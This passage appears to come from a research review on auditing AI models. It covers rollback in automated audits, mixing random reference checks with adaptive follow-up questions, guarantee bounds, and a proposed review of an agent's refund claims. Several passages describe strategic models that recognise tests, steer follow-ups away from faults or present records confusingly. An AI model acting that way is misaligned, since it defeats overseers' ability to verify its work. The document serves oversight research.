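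The new, more realistic seeds also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious and placed them later in the conversation, so some targets missed them. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which could be mistaken for better behaviour. An auditor that waits too long to present an opportunity may therefore learn nothing about how the target would respond to it.

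Later work makes the environment itself more authentic. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* combined a real coding environment with repeated criticism and revision of the auditor's output. The combination tripled the audits' realism score and substantially reduced how often targets said they were being tested. Developers also rely on evidence that involves no questioning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Monitoring real use gives the model no artificial test to recognise, but the overseer has to wait for revealing situations to occur.

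### What rolling back changes

When Petri's auditor rolls a conversation back, the target no longer has the messages after that point, but the auditor still does. Suppose the target urges the manic user in the example to talk to someone they trust before doing anything. The auditor can return to the start, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. If the target now helps, the mention of savings prompted its earlier caution.

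Like copying a conversation, this makes it less important to work out the safest order of questions beforehand. The auditor can also look ahead using the target's real answers instead of simulated ones. Trying three opening questions with three follow-ups each takes 12 replies. The number of replies grows exponentially with depth, so the auditor has to choose which branches to explore.

Some kinds of planning remain useful even when the auditor can roll back the conversation. If a behaviour appears only after ten turns of preparation, the auditor still has to find the sequence that leads to it. Once it has, testing five different eleventh messages takes 15 turns with rollback, compared with 55 if the auditor starts again each time. Each branch contains only 11 turns, so the target has fewer chances to recognise the audit than it would in a single conversation containing all five messages.

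Rolling back doesn't expose a lie that the target would tell in every branch. Questioning memoryless copies in a debate has the same limit. Rolling back can also make a rare failure look common. The seed for the manic user includes an instruction to roll back freely whenever the target refuses or hesitates. If a target gives in only 5% of the time, 14 independent attempts have about a 51% chance of producing at least one failure. To measure how often the target fails, an auditor has to count the abandoned branches too.

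## Can free follow-up questions be combined with a guarantee?

An auditor who follows up clues can find a fault quickly, but a respondent who controls the clues can lead the auditor away from it. Random checks avoid this weakness but are slow. Zhang and colleagues combine the two methods. In each round, the questioner makes a reference check with a probability λ that it sets before the round begins, and otherwise asks whatever the dialogue suggests.

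With λ = 0.5, the conference organizer from the earlier example would toss a coin in each round. On heads, the organizer draws a requirement at random from the complete list. On tails, the organizer can ask about Lee's two sessions or anything else that looks wrong.

### A minimum the respondent can't lower

Because the organizer wrote the list before the dialogue and compares every answer with the original records, a dishonest model can't change what is checked or invent session times. It could still try to answer carefully only during reference checks, but it sees only the question, which could also be a follow-up to one of the organizer's suspicions. Even if the model recognised a check, it couldn't hide a conflict in this example.

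The organizer may change λ during the review, for instance by making fewer random checks after a run of good answers. This lets the model influence λ through its answers, but a lower λ also makes each later pass count for less. Reassuring answers therefore lengthen the review without making a false claim more likely to succeed.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which the follow-up questions never expose anything. Let *c* be the probability that the questioner executes a reference check correctly, and let ρ be the probability that a correctly executed check exposes a false claim. A false claim then fails each round with probability at least *c*λρ, so it passes with probability at most 1 − *c*λρ.

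### How many passes are enough

The questioner rejects the claim at the first failed check. A false claim therefore has to pass every round, and its chance of passing *n* rounds is at most (1 − *c*λρ)ⁿ. To keep this below a limit δ, the questioner needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1 - c\lambda\rho)}$$

If λ varies, the questioner can instead keep a running score that starts at 1. Each pass divides the score by that round's value of 1 − *c*λρ, and a failure sets it to zero. The questioner accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.

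When the claim is false, the score can't rise on average, because a pass divides the score by a number at least as large as the chance of passing. A score that starts at 1 and never averages more than 1 has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. The questioner can therefore check the score after every answer and stop once it is high enough.

A score of 20 doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true. Suppose half of all schedules contain a conflict, and a review accepts 5% of those and 20% of the sound ones. Then one in five accepted schedules has a conflict.

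For a list of 100 requirements, with δ = 0.05 and *c* = 0.9, the formula gives these numbers of passes:

| Faults among 100 requirements | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 332 | 665 | 1,663 |
| 20 | 16 | 32 | 82 |

Zhang and colleagues calculate the figures 332 and 1,663 themselves, and the others follow from their formula. Their list of 100 requirements comes from a conference with only ten sessions. If the organizer has time for 20 rounds and uses them all for random checks, the score reaches only 1.2.

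Halving λ doubles the number of rounds but hardly changes the number of reference checks, since half of 665 is about 332. The follow-ups use the other rounds and don't add to the guarantee.

An organizer usually doesn't know how many conflicts to expect. Stopping after 16 random checks protects against schedules with 20 or more conflicts, but one with a single conflict could still pass 87% of the time.

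Independent random draws are also inefficient for finding a single fault, because they pick some requirements repeatedly. An organizer who checks all 100 once would miss a lone conflict at most 10% of the time. Checking another 56, chosen at random without repeats, lowers that limit to 5%, for a total of 156 checks instead of the 332 needed with independent draws.

### When the conclusion can survive a few errors

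The number of faults needed to make a conclusion wrong can matter more than the choice of λ. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves a related result for a single AI system whose reasoning relies on many human judgements. The system first writes down every judgement it relied on and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change an entry later. It then proves that these judgements lead to its conclusion. The questioner then picks entries at random, and the system reveals them for checking.

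If the conclusion would stay the same with a fraction ε of the judgements wrong, the number of checks needed grows with 1/ε, regardless of the list's length. For example, if only errors in more than 5% of the judgements could change the conclusion, and such errors have changed it, 59 correctly executed random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one. This version of the proof assumes that the system can't break the cryptography.

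The saving disappears when the conclusion depends on every judgement being right, because the questioner may then have to check them all. In debate, a second AI system can point to the wrong step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues can keep the number of human judgements constant. With one respondent, the overseer can try to make the conclusion depend less on any single judgement. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

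The same arithmetic applies to checking an AI system's computations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing a record of training or use into blocks and verifying a random sample. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a single corrupted block, but only about a 12% chance of missing every corrupted block when there are 20.

### What the follow-ups add

Follow-up questions can find faults much faster than random checks, even though the guarantee does not count them. Suppose a schedule has one conflict among its 100 requirements, and the organizer has 20 rounds and carries out 90% of checks correctly. Random checks alone find the conflict about 17% of the time. If half the rounds are follow-ups, and each has a 10% chance of picking the right requirement, the organizer finds the conflict about 64% of the time. If the model steers every follow-up away from the conflict, the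 figure falls to 9%.

Financial auditors make a similar distinction. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a US auditing standard, auditors may select transactions because they look suspicious, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population", so they need a sample to draw conclusions about the whole. In Britain, the FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found that all seven large firms it examined let their teams test such key items first and then sample from the rest.

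Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, tested how much an auditor gains by using earlier results to choose questions. They simulated an AI system that was weak at some chemistry questions. After each answer, their adaptive auditor updated its predictions of where the system would fail and chose the next question from the group with the lowest predicted accuracy. If it predicted no group below the required standard, it explored areas it was still uncertain about. The adaptive auditor detected the weakness far more often than auditors who fixed their sampling plans in advance. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 answers.

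The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a failed audit can prove a weakness, but a pass is evidence of general reliability only if the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that existed. The systems in these experiments weren't trying to hide anything, so the results support greedy follow-ups only with honest respondents.

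### Rejecting true claims

Each extra round is another chance to reject a true claim. The model may cite the wrong record, or the organizer may misread the right one. If the model answers adequately with probability *a*, the chance of accepting a true claim after *n* rounds is at least

$$(a\,c)^n$$

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.9, this is only 19% for 16 rounds and almost zero for 332. These are lower bounds, because not every mistake leads to a rejection, but they show that a checker who is right 90% of the time is unsuitable for a long review.

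Having a second person repeat each failed check would help considerably, if the questioner rejects the claim only when both people find a fault. For 20 faults among 100 requirements and λ = 1, the questioner then needs 17 passes instead of 16. A true claim fails a round only if both people make a mistake, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance rises from 19% to 84%. This assumes the second person is right at least 90% of the time even on the items the first person misread.

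Tolerating failures also makes financial audits longer. The FRC found that two firms let teams plan for one failure when testing a company's internal controls, but only if the sample is 40 items instead of 25.

A review can also be too long, because people make more mistakes as they get tired. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a correctly executed check exposes a false claim 80% of the time. The reviewer carries out the first check correctly 98.5% of the time, and that rate falls by 0.1 percentage points with every round. To accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, the review has to last between 2 and 11 rounds. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such a review.

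A strategic model could exploit human error by presenting accurate records in a confusing way. *c* therefore has to hold for the most confusing answer the model could give, and a reviewer's average success rate isn't enough to establish that.

### Five local checks or one full check

Splitting a review into small checks gives the reviewer more opportunities to make a mistake, but each check may be easier to do correctly. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches using the claim that a 20×20 matrix **C** is the product of two other 20×20 matrices, **A** and **B**.

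In the full check, the reviewer multiplies **A** by **B** and compares the result with **C**. In a local check, the reviewer picks a random column **t** of 20 zeros and ones, and tests whether

$$\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{B}\mathbf{t}) = \mathbf{C}\mathbf{t}$$

If **C** has a wrong entry, one digit of **t** determines whether that entry counts towards the result. The two sides can match for at most one of that digit's two values, so the check exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

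The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Both reviews have the same total budget of effort:

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full check | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five local checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five local checks meet both targets. Four would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones.

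The full check would be perfect if the reviewer made no mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the reviewer carries it out correctly only 93.8% of the time, compared with about 99% for each local check. The result depends on this assumption. If they halve the assumed mental load of the full check, it accepts at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones, so it also meets both targets. The example shows that local checks can be better, but not that they usually are.

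The local checks work here because every entry of **C** can affect the result. In the schedule, a random check covers only one requirement, so it exposes a single conflict 1% of the time instead of 50%. Finding a check that covers many parts of a claim at once may save an overseer hundreds of questions.

### Claims without a list

For many oversight questions, there is nothing to sample at random. Nobody can list every situation in which a hidden goal might affect a model's behaviour, or every input a program might receive. Contested judgements have no agreed records to check against. An overseer can still ask follow-up questions in these cases, but can't calculate ρ and so has no guarantee.

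Sometimes the overseer can replace a broad question that has no list of requirements, such as "Is this agent trustworthy?", with a narrower one that does, such as "Did all 100 of these refunds follow company policy?" Even a perfect answer to the narrower question would leave most of the broad one unanswered.

### A combined review

No published experiment has tested a review that combines random checks, early commitments and greedy follow-ups. The design below is a proposal for such a review of an AI agent that has processed 100 refunds and claims they all followed company policy. The overseer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting this claim if 20 or more refunds broke the policy.

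1. The overseer takes the list of refunds from the payment system, not from the agent, and fixes the claim, the policy and the records. It also sets λ, here to 0.5. The proof requires a complete list and a value of λ fixed before each round, but it doesn't determine which value is best.

2. Before seeing any of the overseer's evidence, the agent gives the amount, the reason and the relevant policy rule for every refund. The overseer saves these answers. Chen and colleagues' proof supports committing before random checks, though only for conclusions that can survive a few errors and with the cryptographic steps included. The experimental support comes from the interviews with mock suspects described earlier. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, recommend a free account followed by late and gradual disclosure as the best current general advice. Whether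 this works on AI models is unknown.

3. In each round, a random number decides between a reference check and a follow-up. The overseer obeys it even when a follow-up seems more urgent, because the proven minimum depends on this. For a reference check, the overseer draws one of the 100 refunds at random, retrieves the original records directly and compares them with the policy. Retrieving the records directly is a proposal to stop the agent from presenting them in a confusing way.

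4. For a follow-up, the overseer asks the checkable question that it expects to reveal the most, and shows its own evidence only after the agent has answered. Experiments with honest respondents support choosing questions this way. With a strategic agent, the follow-ups may still find something, but they add nothing to the guarantee. The overseer could also ask them in a copy of the conversation, so that any evidence it discloses doesn't warn the agent in the original. This, too, is untested.

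5. If a check fails, a second person repeats it, and the overseer rejects the claim if both find a violation. This step is a proposal. The proof can accommodate it if the overseer replaces *c* with the probability that both people are right.

6. The overseer accepts the claim after 32 rounds without a confirmed violation, not counting requests for clarification. This number assumes that each person is right at least 95% of the time, including when repeating a check. If every refund followed the policy, the chance of acceptance is then at least 92%. If time runs out first, the overseer doesn't accept the claim, but hasn't shown it to be false either.

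7. If the agent corrects its work and makes a new claim, the overseer starts a new review. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers only one review of one fixed claim, so an agent with ten attempts could have up to a 40% chance of getting a false claim accepted at least once. To keep the total below 5%, the overseer can limit each of the ten reviews to 0.5%, which raises the number of passes in each from 32 to 57.
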